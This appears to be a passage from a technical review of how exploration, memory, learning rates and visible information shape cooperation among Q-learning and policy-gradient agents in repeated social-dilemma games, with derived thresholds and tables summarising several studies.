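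Both agents were ε-greedy Q-learners (ε = 0.1, α = 0.05, γ = 0.9) with a single-row table and optimistic starting values. They settled on defection only when g was low. At higher values of g they cooperated most of the time, but cooperation broke down at irregular intervals and returned after a short spell of mutual defection.

Here is one cycle with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, for agents that ignore future rewards:

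1. Both agents prefer cooperation and choose it in 95% of rounds. It earns them about 2, and they update its value constantly. Defecting usually earns 3, but they try it in only 5% of rounds, so its value climbs slowly.
2. One agent's value for defection overtakes its value for cooperation, and it starts to defect. Its partner now gets −1 for cooperating, so the partner soon switches too.
3. Both now earn about 0 in most rounds, and the value of defection falls quickly. They rarely try cooperation, so its value still reflects the time when the other agent cooperated.
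4. The value of defection drops below this stale value of cooperation, and both agents go back to cooperating at almost the same time.

An observer might take step 3 for punishment, but neither agent knows what the other did. Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling.

Geng and colleagues worked out when the pattern can last, for two agents that learn slowly and start with the same values. The condition is

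ε < 1 − √(c/b),

which matches Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold for the free-rider game. With b = 3 and c = 1 it gives ε < 0.42. Below the threshold there is a pseudo-equilibrium, a resting point at which the two actions have equal estimated values and the agents keep crossing from one preference to the other. Mutual defection remains stable as well, so agents need sufficiently optimistic starting values to end up in the cycles.

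Geng and colleagues also derived the share of time for which cooperation is the greedy action. Adding the exploratory actions gives a cooperation rate of

½ + ½ · √[(b(1 − ε)² − c) / (b − c)].

| Exploration rate ε (b = 3, c = 1) | Share of time cooperation is greedy | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% |

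More exploration lowers cooperation gradually until the threshold, where the cooperation rate drops from 50% to 21%. The remaining cooperation comes only from exploration by agents that prefer to defect.

At ε = 0.1, the agents underestimate the value of defection. They prefer defection only 3% of the time, but 37% of all updates to its estimated value happen in these short phases, because that is when they defect most. They therefore estimate that defection is worth about 1.85, the same as cooperation, although it would earn 2.77 against a partner that cooperates in 92% of rounds regardless of what they do.

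The condition does not include the discount factor, and the cycles occur even at γ = 0. The middling cooperation rate here therefore cannot result from trouble with long-term dependencies, as *LMFPPO-UBP* proposes.

### Too little exploration or uneven updates

Geng and colleagues attribute this cooperation to too little exploration, because it disappears above the threshold. But in the free-rider game with g = 1.8, the threshold is about 67%, far above the 10% or less that researchers normally use.

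Banchio and Mantegazza identify the cause more precisely as the unequal rates at which agents update their two values. They prove that a learner who updates the values of all its actions at the same rate learns the dominant action, here defection, even if it rarely explores. A learner can do this by working out after each round what the other action would have earned and updating both values.

An agent could do that if it knew the payoffs and saw its partner's action after the round. Giving memoryless agents this information would therefore end their cooperation. Hiding it raises cooperation in this game by keeping the agents from noticing that they could earn more.

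Uneven updates can also make temporary cooperation look permanent. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied memoryless agents in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents chose actions by a Boltzmann rule, a smooth alternative to ε-greedy choice. In one run with γ = 0.8, they started with cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70% and soon seemed to settle on mutual cooperation. About two million steps later, cooperation collapsed, and the pair ended in oscillations that never died out.

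As the agents' estimate of cooperation's value rises, they almost stop trying defection, so their estimate of defection's value stays out of date. At the temperature Goll and colleagues used, an agent whose two estimates differ by 10 takes the lower-valued action about once in 22,000 rounds. If the run had been stopped after a million steps, cooperation would have appeared stable. Earlier mathematical models, which assumed that agents update both values equally often, predicted that the pair would settle within a few hundred steps at a cooperation rate of about 23%.

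The oscillations appeared only when γ exceeded about 0.75. A memoryless agent cannot influence its partner's later play through a strategy, but γ still affects learning. When the partner's behaviour changes, the correct values of both actions shift by an amount that grows with γ, and the rarely updated value lags behind. A difference in cooperation between two discount factors may therefore have nothing to do with foresight.

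### When single rounds matter

When learning rates are larger than Geng and colleagues assume, one unusual round can reverse an agent's preference. The effect on cooperation then depends on whether chance disrupts cooperation or defection more easily.

Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that memoryless agents that ignore future rewards always end in defection under ε-greedy exploration, in the limit where exploration becomes very rare. To escape mutual defection, both agents must try cooperation in the same round, because a lone cooperator gets the lowest payoff and learns that cooperation is bad. Cooperation can begin to break down when just one agent tries defection. At ε = 0.01, both agents try the action they currently rate lower in about one round in 40,000, and at least one of them does so in about one round in 100.

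With Boltzmann exploration, the learning rate and the payoffs decide the outcome. In the notation of the first section, the agents end up cooperating if

2 · Σ (P − q_l) < R − P, summed from l = 1 to z,

and defecting if the left side is larger. Here

q_l = R − (1 − α)^(l − 1) · (R − S)

is the value of cooperation after l − 1 joint attempts at it. That value starts at S, and z is the number of attempts needed to raise it to at least P. The left side measures how unlikely it is that both agents keep trying cooperation while it still looks worse. The right side measures how unlikely it is that one agent tries defection while both prefer cooperation.

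Take the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, where R = 4, P = 0 and S = −1:

- At α = 0.1, three joint attempts are enough. The values on the way are −1, −0.5 and −0.05, so the left side is 3.1. This is less than 4, and the agents end up cooperating.
- At α = 0.05, they need five attempts and the left side is 5.2, so they end up defecting.

Halving the learning rate turns lasting cooperation into lasting defection, even though the game and what the agents see stay the same. The formula does not include the payoff T, the temptation to defect. Dolgopolov also proved that a low enough learning rate always leads to defection.

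Dolgopolov's result for ε-greedy agents seems to contradict the pseudo-equilibrium, in which rarer exploration brings more cooperation, because the two calculations take their limits in a different order. Geng and colleagues make the learning rate tiny, so that a pair of agents stays in the region where it started. Dolgopolov keeps the learning rate fixed and waits long enough for even very rare events to happen. A simulation of ordinary length can resemble either result. This is particularly true if ε falls to zero during the run, as in many pricing simulations, because exploration may end before the rare event happens.

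### Agents that remember one round

Agents that remember one round can also cooperate for a strategic reason, because win-stay, lose-shift can be stable. But if they never stop exploring and learning, chance will eventually make them abandon any strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore kept α and ε constant and measured the share of time a pair spent in each of the 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of strategies, rather than which combination it converged to.

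They predicted these shares from a simple idea. A pair leaves a strategy when noise reverses the order of the two values in some row of the table, and the most vulnerable row is the one where the values are closest. Cooperation should then dominate when the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift is larger than the smallest gap under always defect. This gives the boundary

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε) · [2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}.

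In the donation game it simplifies to

γ > 2c / {(1 − ε) · [b(1 − ε) − c]},

exactly twice the discount factor at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable. With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the strategy is stable above γ = 0.32 but should dominate only above 0.63. At ε = 0.2 it needs 0.83. With b = 3 and c = 1 it is stable above 0.65 at ε = 0.1, yet the prediction is that it never dominates. Agents may spend most of their time defecting even though they could sustain cooperation, and more exploration makes this more likely.

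Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds each. They evaluated it with the macro F1 score, which is higher when a rule identifies more cases of each kind with fewer false alarms. A perfect rule scores 1, and one that always makes the same prediction scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, which is high for a rule that ignores the learning rate and the size of the fluctuations.

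The score depends on how cooperation is defined, though. The boundary scored about 0.95 at predicting whether the agents spent less than half their time in mutual defection, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether they spent at least half of it in mutual cooperation. Near the boundary, on the side where it predicts cooperation, one agent cooperated while the other defected in many rounds, and the two agents took each role about equally often. So the boundary predicts when a pair escapes mutual defection, but such a pair may still cooperate only part of the time.

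Meylahn and Schäfer count lose-shift, the alternating strategy from the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, among the cooperative strategies. Two agents that both follow it cooperate about half the time, even though their strategies do not change.

These tests used values of at least 0.1 for both α and ε. When both were much lower, pairs with different starting values often still behaved differently after 200 million rounds. The Q-learners in *TUC-PPO* ran for 10,000 rounds, so their cooperation rates could easily depend on the learners' starting values.

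### Larger fluctuations can help agents leave defection

Fluctuations can also promote cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer cite Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), who found that the randomness inherent in learning can have this effect in batched Q-learning.

Larger batches make each update less random. Geng and colleagues derived that the fluctuations are proportional to 1/√B, where B is the number of interactions per batch, so an agent needs four times as many interactions per batch to halve them. They tested the effect of batch size in a one-round Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, using two Q-learners in self-play that started out defecting. The agents moved to cooperation sooner with smaller batches.

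For rare exploration and large batches, the rates at which agents leave each outcome depend mainly on these factors:

- leaving mutual defection: exp[−B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²)]
- leaving mutual cooperation: exp[−B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²)]

With these payoffs and α = 0.1, the exponent is −0.625B for leaving defection and −40B for leaving cooperation, so cooperation is much harder to leave than defection. Adding 16 interactions to each batch makes escaping defection about 22,000 times rarer. Learners with very accurate updates can therefore remain stuck in defection for an entire experiment.

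Noise raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt because cooperation was a stable outcome and was harder to leave than defection. If defection were harder to leave, the same noise would favour defection. A one-round social dilemma has no stable cooperative outcome, and noisy estimates only pull the cooperation rate towards one half, as in the lattice calculation.

Geng and colleagues use the same fluctuations to explain why their Q-learners switched from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift in the repeated game, although both strategies are stable. In games on networks, agents with fewer connections reached cooperation sooner. This fits the explanation because those agents collected fewer interactions per batch.

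Fluctuations can keep agents moving among outcomes when none is much harder to leave than the others. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) examined agents that choose among always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, and update after a limited number of rounds. The noise from this limited sample can keep them cycling between cooperation and defection.

### Gradual exploration under an entropy bonus

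An ε-greedy agent's probability of cooperating jumps between two values, which are 95% and 5% when ε = 0.1. A policy-gradient learner changes this probability gradually and can settle at any value in between.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analysed actor-critic learners with an entropy bonus of weight η. For an agent that cooperates with probability p, they track the log-odds z = log[p / (1 − p)], which change at a rate proportional to

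Q(C) − Q(D) − ηz,

where Q(C) and Q(D) are the values of cooperating and defecting. The value difference pushes the agent towards the better action, while the term ηz pulls it back towards even odds. Old preferences fade over a time of about 1/η, so an agent keeps a strong preference only while the values continue to support it.

The agent comes to rest where z = [Q(C) − Q(D)] / η. In the memoryless donation game the difference is always −c, so the resting point is

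p = 1 / (1 + e^(c/η)).

With c = 1, the cooperation rate is 12% at η = 0.5, 27% at η = 1 and 42% at η = 3. The rate never exceeds 50%, however large the bonus, whereas ε-greedy Q-learners in the pseudo-equilibrium always cooperate more than half the time. More exploration therefore raises cooperation among these policy learners and lowers it among the cycling Q-learners, although both play the same game with equally limited observations.

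Geng and colleagues proved that, without an entropy bonus, no fixed point at which agents still use both actions can attract nearby policies. A steady, intermediate cooperation rate among policy learners therefore suggests that an entropy bonus or some other factor is keeping it there.

The bonus can also make real cooperation possible, as they found in a game where the agents' actions change the environment. Cooperation has b = 5 and c = 1 while the environment is productive. Any defection degrades it, and nobody earns anything until it recovers, which has a 5% probability each round. The table gives the stable cooperation probabilities in the productive state at γ = 0.9, calculated from their equilibrium condition for the values of η they examined.

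| Entropy weight η | Stable cooperation probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | 51% |

At η = 0.5, agents with a strong initial preference for defection keep defecting. At η = 1.5, the bonus weakens this preference, and the agents try cooperation often enough to keep the environment productive for a while. The value of cooperating then rises until all of them cooperate. At η = 5.5, the bonus weakens the preference for cooperation as well. A larger bonus also let PPO variants cooperate at lower enhancement factors on the lattice, but a bonus does not create an incentive to cooperate if the game has none.

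### What to measure

A cooperation rate of 50% can come from agents that switch back and forth, runs that end in opposite outcomes, noisy value estimates, or policies that randomise. An average over agents or runs does not show which of these happened. To find out, researchers would need to record each agent's greedy action at every observation (or its action probabilities, for a policy learner) throughout several runs with different starting values.

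| Source of the middling rate | What the record of one run shows | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of runs | Nearly all cooperation or nearly all defection | Other starting values lead to the opposite outcome |
| Switching between stable strategies | Long stretches of one strategy pair, then another | All starting values give the same shares of time |
| Spontaneous coupling | Both agents change their greedy action almost together | It vanishes when agents update both actions every round |
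| Noisy estimates | Agents change their greedy actions at unrelated times | Changes become rarer with a lower α or larger batches |
| Randomising policy | Action probabilities stay at a middling level | The level shifts with the entropy bonus |

Meylahn and Schäfer compared ten starting points, which is a good test for a mixture of runs. They accepted a result only if the shares of time spent in the main strategy pairs differed by less than five percentage points across all ten.

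Counting how often two partners choose the same action helps detect coupling. If two agents each cooperate 60% of the time, independently of each other, they match in 52% of rounds. In the pseudo-equilibrium with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.4, agents also cooperate 60% of the time but match in 68% of rounds.

On the lattice, the Q-learners in *PPO-ACT* fluctuated around 42% cooperation at r = 4.0. Coupling across the whole grid does not explain this, because if all 40,000 agents had switched together, the curve would have swung between nearly everyone cooperating and nearly everyone defecting. Neighbours may have switched together in small groups, each agent may have switched at random, or 42% of the agents may have settled on cooperation and the rest on defection. Counting how often each agent's greedy action changed, and checking whether its neighbours' changed at the same time, would show which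 of these happened.

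## Repeated-game simulations that vary what Q-learners can see

On the lattice, what an agent can see, how many partners it has and how noisy its payoffs are tend to change together, as they did when Ku and colleagues raised the number of neighbours. But in repeated games between pairs or in small populations, researchers can change what the agents see without changing the algorithm or the payoffs. Showing Q-learners more raises cooperation in some experiments, but in others it makes little difference or helps defectors find victims. These mixed results suggest that hidden information is not the main reason Q-learners cooperate too little.

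### How much of the past an agent remembers

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied how many past rounds a Q-learner could see, how it stored them and how long it explored. Some agents used a table with a fixed window of past rounds, while others used a recurrent network, which can in principle retain events from arbitrarily far back. Every agent learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat partner but had difficulties against another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites attribute these difficulties to the partner's adaptation and to the lack of built-in knowledge that would encourage cooperation.

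Agents with long windows, tables and long exploration did best. Tables learned faster and gave better results than simple recurrent networks, and Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011) cite this comparison in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* as their reason for using tables. The agents with recurrent networks had access to the most history but did worse than agents with a fixed window.

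*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows how memory and exploration interact in a much larger experiment. The researchers gave pairs of Q-learners a memory of both players' actions in the last one, two or three rounds. A lone defector earned 50 and its partner 12, mutual defection gave each player 25, and mutual cooperation gave each R = 32, 40 or 48. Exploration faded to zero over time, and the researchers set how fast it faded based on how often an agent would try each entry in its Q-table through random exploration alone. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

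The table below shows how many percentage points the cooperation rate changed when the agents remembered more than one round. The figures are calculated from the gaps that Kasberger and colleagues report between Q-learners and a fixed human benchmark.

| γ | R | Two rounds, 20 random tries | Three rounds, 20 random tries | Two rounds, 1,000 random tries | Three rounds, 1,000 random tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
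| 0.90 | 40 | +3 | −18 | −3 | −2 |
| 0.90 | 48 | −7 | −14 | +18 | +12 |
| 0.95 | 40 | −10 | −14 | +12 | +6 |
| 0.95 | 48 | −11 | −14 | +9 | +9 |

A longer memory usually lowered cooperation when the agents explored little, but raised it in three of the four games when they explored fifty times as much. A likely reason is that the Q-table grows with memory, from 4 rows to 16 and then 64, and each extra row is another situation in which the agent has to learn what its partner will do while the partner is still changing. Kasberger and colleagues found that, averaged over all their settings, memory length changed cooperation by about one percentage point, far less than the payoffs or the discount factor did.

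Changing the rewards can also change cooperation when the agents' information stays the same. Vassiliades and colleagues let their Q-learners see both players' last actions and replaced the game's payoffs with internal rewards found by an evolutionary search. The original payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, P = −2 and S = −3. The internal rewards were T = 3.81, R = 1.76, P = −44.82 and S = −46.32, which still form a prisoner's dilemma but punish mutual defection much more heavily. Cooperation rose, especially with a high learning rate and a low discount factor. This result fits the stability condition for win-stay, lose-shift, which in a general prisoner's dilemma is γ > (T − R)/(R − P). The new rewards lower that threshold from 0.17 to 0.04.

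### Whose last action the agent sees

Many of the lattice studies let each agent see only its own last action. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) criticises this design for giving agents too little information about their surroundings. One might therefore expect agents to cooperate more if they saw their partner's last action instead.

Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception*, found the opposite. Two Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0, while a lone defector got 1 + d and its partner got −d, where d is the dilemma strength. This is a donation game with cost d and benefit 1 + d. Each agent saw only one past action, so its Q-table had two rows, and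 the researchers varied whose action it saw. They measured cooperation after 300 million rounds.

| What the agents see | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Each sees its partner's last action | Cooperation is unstable even at small d, and gives way to mutual defection as d rises |
| Each sees its own last action | Mutual cooperation lasts up to d ≈ 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.32 the starting values decide between cooperation and defection. Above 0.32 only defection lasts |
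| Both see the same agent's last action | A similar transition, but in the middle range a single run keeps switching between near-full cooperation and near-full defection |

When both agents saw their partner's action, the cooperation rate clustered around 0%, 50% and 100%. The 50% cluster fits the long periods Zheng and colleagues describe in which one agent exploited the other. At d = 0.2, they varied the learning rate and the discount factor, and cooperation did not emerge with any combination.

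The timing of the Q-learning update explains why seeing the partner helps so little. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and the agent defects in round 1. The partner retaliates in round 2, and the agent first observes this at the start of round 3. But the update for the round-1 defection uses only the round-1 payoff and the observation at the start of round 2, which is the partner's round-1 action, chosen before the partner could react. The future term is therefore the same whether the agent cooperated or defected, so the value of defecting is higher by d at any discount factor. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that such agents cannot determine their own next state.

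This is another case of merged states. The agent's state omits its own last move, so the agent can't distinguish the situations in which its partner has reason to retaliate.

An agent that sees its own last action determines its next observation, so its two actions can have different future terms. But its partner sees only its own actions, so the partner cannrespond to a defection. At d = 0.2, cooperating forever with a cooperative partner is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, while defecting once and then cooperating again is worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.2. Mutual cooperation therefore fails the stability test from the theory of Q-learners and policy learners, even though it lasted for hundreds of millions of rounds in the simulations.

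The cooperation probably depends on the partner's learning. If one agent keeps defecting, its partner earns −d each time it cooperates, lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating, and soon defects as well. The first agent then earns low payoffs, so its Q-values for the state "I have just defected" fall, and they stay low after cooperation resumes. The partner's adaptation therefore acts as a punishment, even though neither agent can observe what the other did. The spontaneous cooperation among memoryless agents in the free-rider game also relied on outdated estimates.

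When both agents see the action of the same agent, here called the visible agent, one of them has an advantage. In the runs at d = 0.2 that Zheng and colleagues analysed, the visible agent's partner was usually the first to abandon mutual cooperation. The visible agent kept cooperating for a while, then began to defect in response to its losses, and its partner returned to cooperation. Each episode lowered the visible agent's estimate of what it would gain by cooperating after it had defected. Eventually that estimate fell so far that cooperation collapsed, and cooperation returned only after both agents had tried it in the same round.

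This unequal arrangement nevertheless reached full cooperation about ten times faster than the one in which each agent saw its own action. It also produced more cooperation in harsher games, averaging about 25% at d = 0.3 compared with 15%, but less below d = 0.26.

Seeing the partner's last action helps only agents that also see their own. An agent that sees both can play win-stay, lose-shift, which is stable up to d ≈ 0.87 at these settings. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Ding's group in which pairs with a long memory of past experience and a high discount factor sustained a high level of cooperation with this strategy. Between d = 0.32 and 0.87, agents that see only their own last action end in defection, although a stable cooperative strategy would be available if they saw both actions.

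This also helps to explain a result that seems to conflict with other studies. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that two Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma learn to defect every time unless they can choose their partners. Their payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. At their exploration rate of 0.05, win-stay, lose-shift would be stable for γ above 0.57, and they used γ = 0.99. But the strategy requires an agent to know both players' last actions, and these agents saw only their partner's.

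### Information for choosing partners

When agents can choose their partners, those with a cooperative record get to play more games with other cooperators, and information about third parties becomes useful. In *Partner Selection*, every agent saw the last action of every possible partner. The agents first learned to pick cooperative partners and exploit them. Some of the victims then learned to retaliate, exploitation became less rewarding, and most agents ended up playing tit-for-tat.

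In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) removed most of that information. Their 30 agents used a Q-table to play and a deep Q-network to choose partners, with the same payoffs as in the earlier experiment. Each agent remembered only the last action that each of the others had played against it. Mutual cooperation fell below 20% of games, and the most common outcome was one agent exploiting another.

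The researchers then restored a little information by letting one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember what both players did. Mutual cooperation rose above 90% and stayed there. In a population of 50, it reached about 85%, and adding a second observer per game raised it above 90%. In a related test, agents had access to everyone's latest action only some of the time. Access 30% of the time was enough for about 85% mutual cooperation.

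This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that hidden information can make Q-learners cooperate less than they otherwise could. Leung and colleagues attribute it to how the agents chose partners. With only their own experience, agents kept returning to a partner they knew and suffered when that partner changed its behaviour. They picked an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 when there were observers. Agents that played tit-for-tat also played more games, which gave them more chances to punish defectors.

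Cooperation also depended on which agents learned from each game and how much they explored. In the original design, only the agent that did the choosing updated its estimate of the partnership. When Leung and colleagues let both partners learn from each game, mutual cooperation rose from under 20% to over 40%, without any observers. In the version with observers, raising the exploration rate ε from 0.01 to 0.05 kept mutual cooperation below 80%, because more agents became unconditional cooperators and the population became less resistant to defectors.

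In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) gave agents extra information, which lowered cooperation. Each of the 32 agents could choose any other as a partner. Agents chose partners using Soft Actor-Critic, an actor-critic method with an entropy bonus, and played using a deep Q-network. They saw a candidate's last 1, 5 or 10 actions and, in half of the conditions, a number identifying the candidate. Each condition had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

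When agents could not see one another's identities, longer histories delayed mutual cooperation but did not significantly change its final level. Son and colleagues attribute the delay to defectors using longer histories to find partners that will not punish them. A defector that sees only one cooperative action cannot tell whether it came from an unconditional cooperator or a retaliator, so it risks punishment if it picks that partner. Over ten actions, a retaliator will usually have defected at least once, so the defector can select agents that have only cooperated.

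When the agents saw identities and only one past action, mutual cooperation rose to about 0.4, then fell, ending below 0.3. When they saw identities and five or ten past actions, it ended above 0.5, which was not significantly different from the runs without identities.

Son and colleagues argue that identities make learning easier for defectors than for cooperators. Few agents choose a defector, so it plays mostly against the partners it selects and needs to learn only that defecting against them earns more reward. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately which of them to retaliate against. With an anonymous one-action history, a network has to distinguish only two situations, and retaliation learned against one defector applies to all defectors. Adding 31 possible identities raises the number of situations to 62.

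This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Both the network that played and the network that chose partners received the identity numbers, and partner choices became highly concentrated on a few agents. Showing identities to only one of the networks would reveal whether the harm came from how agents played or from whom they picked.

In a separate set of runs, Son and colleagues kept the information fixed and changed who could meet whom. Each agent saw only the last action of its opponent, which was drawn at random from its neighbours on a graph. On most random graphs with more than a fifth of all possible links, the population ended in complete mutual defection. Mutual defection was often much rarer on sparser graphs with longer paths between agents. In graphs that began as regular rings, mutual defection stayed below 60% of games when the average path was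 longer than 3.5 links and exceeded 90% when it was shorter than 3. The agents had the same limited information in all these runs, so the large differences in cooperation must have another cause.

### When agents misperceive the game

Barfuss and Mann studied uncertainty about the game itself, rather than about other agents as in all the experiments above. In each round, two agents faced either a prisoner's dilemma or a Stag Hunt, with equal probability. In both games, mutual cooperation gave each agent 5, mutual defection gave each 0, and a lone cooperator got −1. Only the lone defector's payoff differed, at 6 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the Stag Hunt. The agents observed which game they were in, but with an error probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 50%. They used equations to compute the average course of learning, rather than simulating individual Q-learners, and started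 from 100 random policies at each error probability.

With perfect perception, the agents always learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, while most starting points led to cooperation in the Stag Hunt. The average reward over the two games was 2.5. A little noise made outcomes worse because the agents sometimes defected in a Stag Hunt by mistake. But above a critical noise level, a new stable outcome appeared in which both agents cooperated whatever they saw and earned 5 per round.

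The critical level follows from the payoffs, at least for agents that rarely explore. Suppose the partner always cooperates, and the agent sees a prisoner's dilemma with error probability ν. Defecting then earns on average

6(1 − ν) + 2ν = 6 − 4ν,

while cooperating earns 5. Cooperation is better when ν exceeds 25%. Mutual defection remains stable as well, so some starting points still lead to an average reward of 0.

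In the terms used here, the noise removes the social dilemma, though Barfuss and Mann describe this as overcoming one. An agent that can't tell the games apart effectively plays their average. In that average game, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 and cooperating with one earns 5, so cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator. Hiding information can therefore help cooperation, but only because it keeps agents from recognizing when defection would earn more.

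The benefit depends on both agents being equally ignorant. When only one agent's perception was noisy, that agent learned to cooperate in both games, while the well-informed agent still defected in every prisoner's dilemma. If the noisy perception is fully uninformative, the payoffs imply that the informed agent earns (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 per round and the other earns (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The informed agent earns 3 more than it would if both perceived perfectly, and its partner earns 0.5 less. The uninformed agent would do worse by always defecting, since it would earn only 1.

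### People and Q-learners in the same game

Kasberger and colleagues used human players as a benchmark for Q-learners' cooperation rates in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The versions combined the three values of R with discount factors of 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. For people, the discount factor was the probability that the game would continue for another round. The human data came from earlier laboratory studies and from 240 new participants.

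Higher rewards for mutual cooperation (R) and higher discount factors (γ) generally raised cooperation among both people and Q-learners, although both cooperated slightly less at γ = 0.95 than at 0.90 when R was 48. With the standard settings, which gave the Q-learners a memory of one round, people cooperated more in all twelve versions of the game and significantly more in eight. The Q-learners never averaged more than 60% cooperation. The largest gap was at γ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and Q-learners 0.35%.

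With much more exploration, the Q-learners cooperated slightly more than people at γ = 0.95 when R was 40 or 48, but their cooperation rates moved further from people's in several of the less favourable games.

Differences in strategy explain part of the gap. When cooperation was attractive, people mostly played tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Q-learners that kept the same partner throughout hardly ever learned grim trigger and relied more on win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at R = 32, because a defection gains 50 − 32 = 18 and the round of mutual defection that follows loses at most 32 − 25 = 7. This contradicts Kasberger and colleagues, who call it an equilibrium at R = 32 and γ = 0.95. Grim trigger is stable at R = 32 when γ is above 0.72. In the version with γ = 0.95 and extensive exploration, 92% of the Q-learners learned to always defect, whereas people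 cooperated at least 44% of the time.

The Q-learners also often adopted a strategy of cooperating only after both players had defected, which people did not use. Kasberger and colleagues call it win-shift, lose-shift, and it is the alternating strategy in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. At R = 48, it was the most common strategy for both γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.95. Two agents that play it there average 36.5 per round, compared with 48 for steady cooperation.

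The agents in these pairs saw everything that had happened in the previous round, which gave them enough information to play win-stay, lose-shift, a stable strategy in this game. Yet many settled at exactly 50% cooperation, and hidden past actions cannot explain that rate. The strategy that produced it became less common when the researchers kept exploration at 5% or above, which suggests that agents had stopped exploring before they learned what a defection would earn.

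The comparison with people is limited because the human rates include rounds in which players were still learning, while the researchers measured the Q-learners only after training. Training ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds or when the run reached a billion. People can also remember a whole match, although giving the Q-learners a longer memory did not close the gap at the standard level of exploration.

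Unlike the Q-learners, people also switched partners between matches. When Kasberger and colleagues made Q-learners switch partners within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% except at γ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. Most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Switching partners lowered cooperation even though the agents still saw both players' actions from the previous round.

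In the experiments by Leung and colleagues, observers raised cooperation because they exposed defectors to retaliation. Visible identities lowered cooperation in the experiments by Son and colleagues, because defectors could use them more easily than cooperators could. Hidden information alone therefore cannot explain why Q-learners cooperate too little. Cooperation also depends on whether an agent can connect its own action to the response, and whether the same information makes other agents easier to exploit.

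### Where PPO might behave differently

None of the experiments that varied the agents' information trained a policy-gradient method to play the dilemma. Son and colleagues used an actor-critic method to choose partners, but they used it in every condition, so it gives no comparison. Vassiliades and colleagues trained networks of simulated spiking neurons to play the dilemma and found that they behaved much like their table-based agents. One set of runs used a rule that follows the gradient of expected reward. But they compared learning rules and settings without varying what the networks could see of the game. The results therefore don't show whether PPO would respond to information as Q-learners do.

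The two-player design by Zheng and colleagues would be the best place to find out, because the theory gives different predictions for different views. If each agent sees only its partner's last action, one-step Q-learning misses the retaliation, but PPO's longer returns include it. Let s be the amount by which a partner is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Counting only the next round's response, PPO would estimate the advantage of cooperating as

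−d + γλ(1 + d)s.

At d = 0.2, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, this is positive when s exceeds about 0.2. A PPO agent would then learn to cooperate with a partner that is responsive enough, while a Q-learner would defect with the same partner. But an untrained partner responds about equally to both actions, so two PPO agents that start from scratch might defect before either becomes responsive enough.

If each agent sees only its own last action, the prediction reverses, and PPO should defect at dilemma strengths below 0.22, where the Q-learners kept cooperating. PPO keeps the policies fixed during a batch of experience, so a partner that can't see a defection can't respond to it within that batch. Longer returns would only show more accurately that defection earns more reward.

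## Deep reinforcement learning in social dilemmas that unfold over many steps

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can cooperate by choosing a single action. In the grid-world games of deep reinforcement learning, cooperating can take a long series of moves, such as walking to a river, cleaning it and walking back, and any benefit arrives much later. If Q-learning struggles with long-term dependencies, as *LMFPPO-UBP* proposes, policy-gradient methods should have their clearest advantage in these games. No study seems to have compared the two families in such a game with the same rewards, the same limited view and enough runs of each. In the runs closest to such a comparison, PPO cooperates less than deep Q-learning.

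### Games in which cooperation takes many moves

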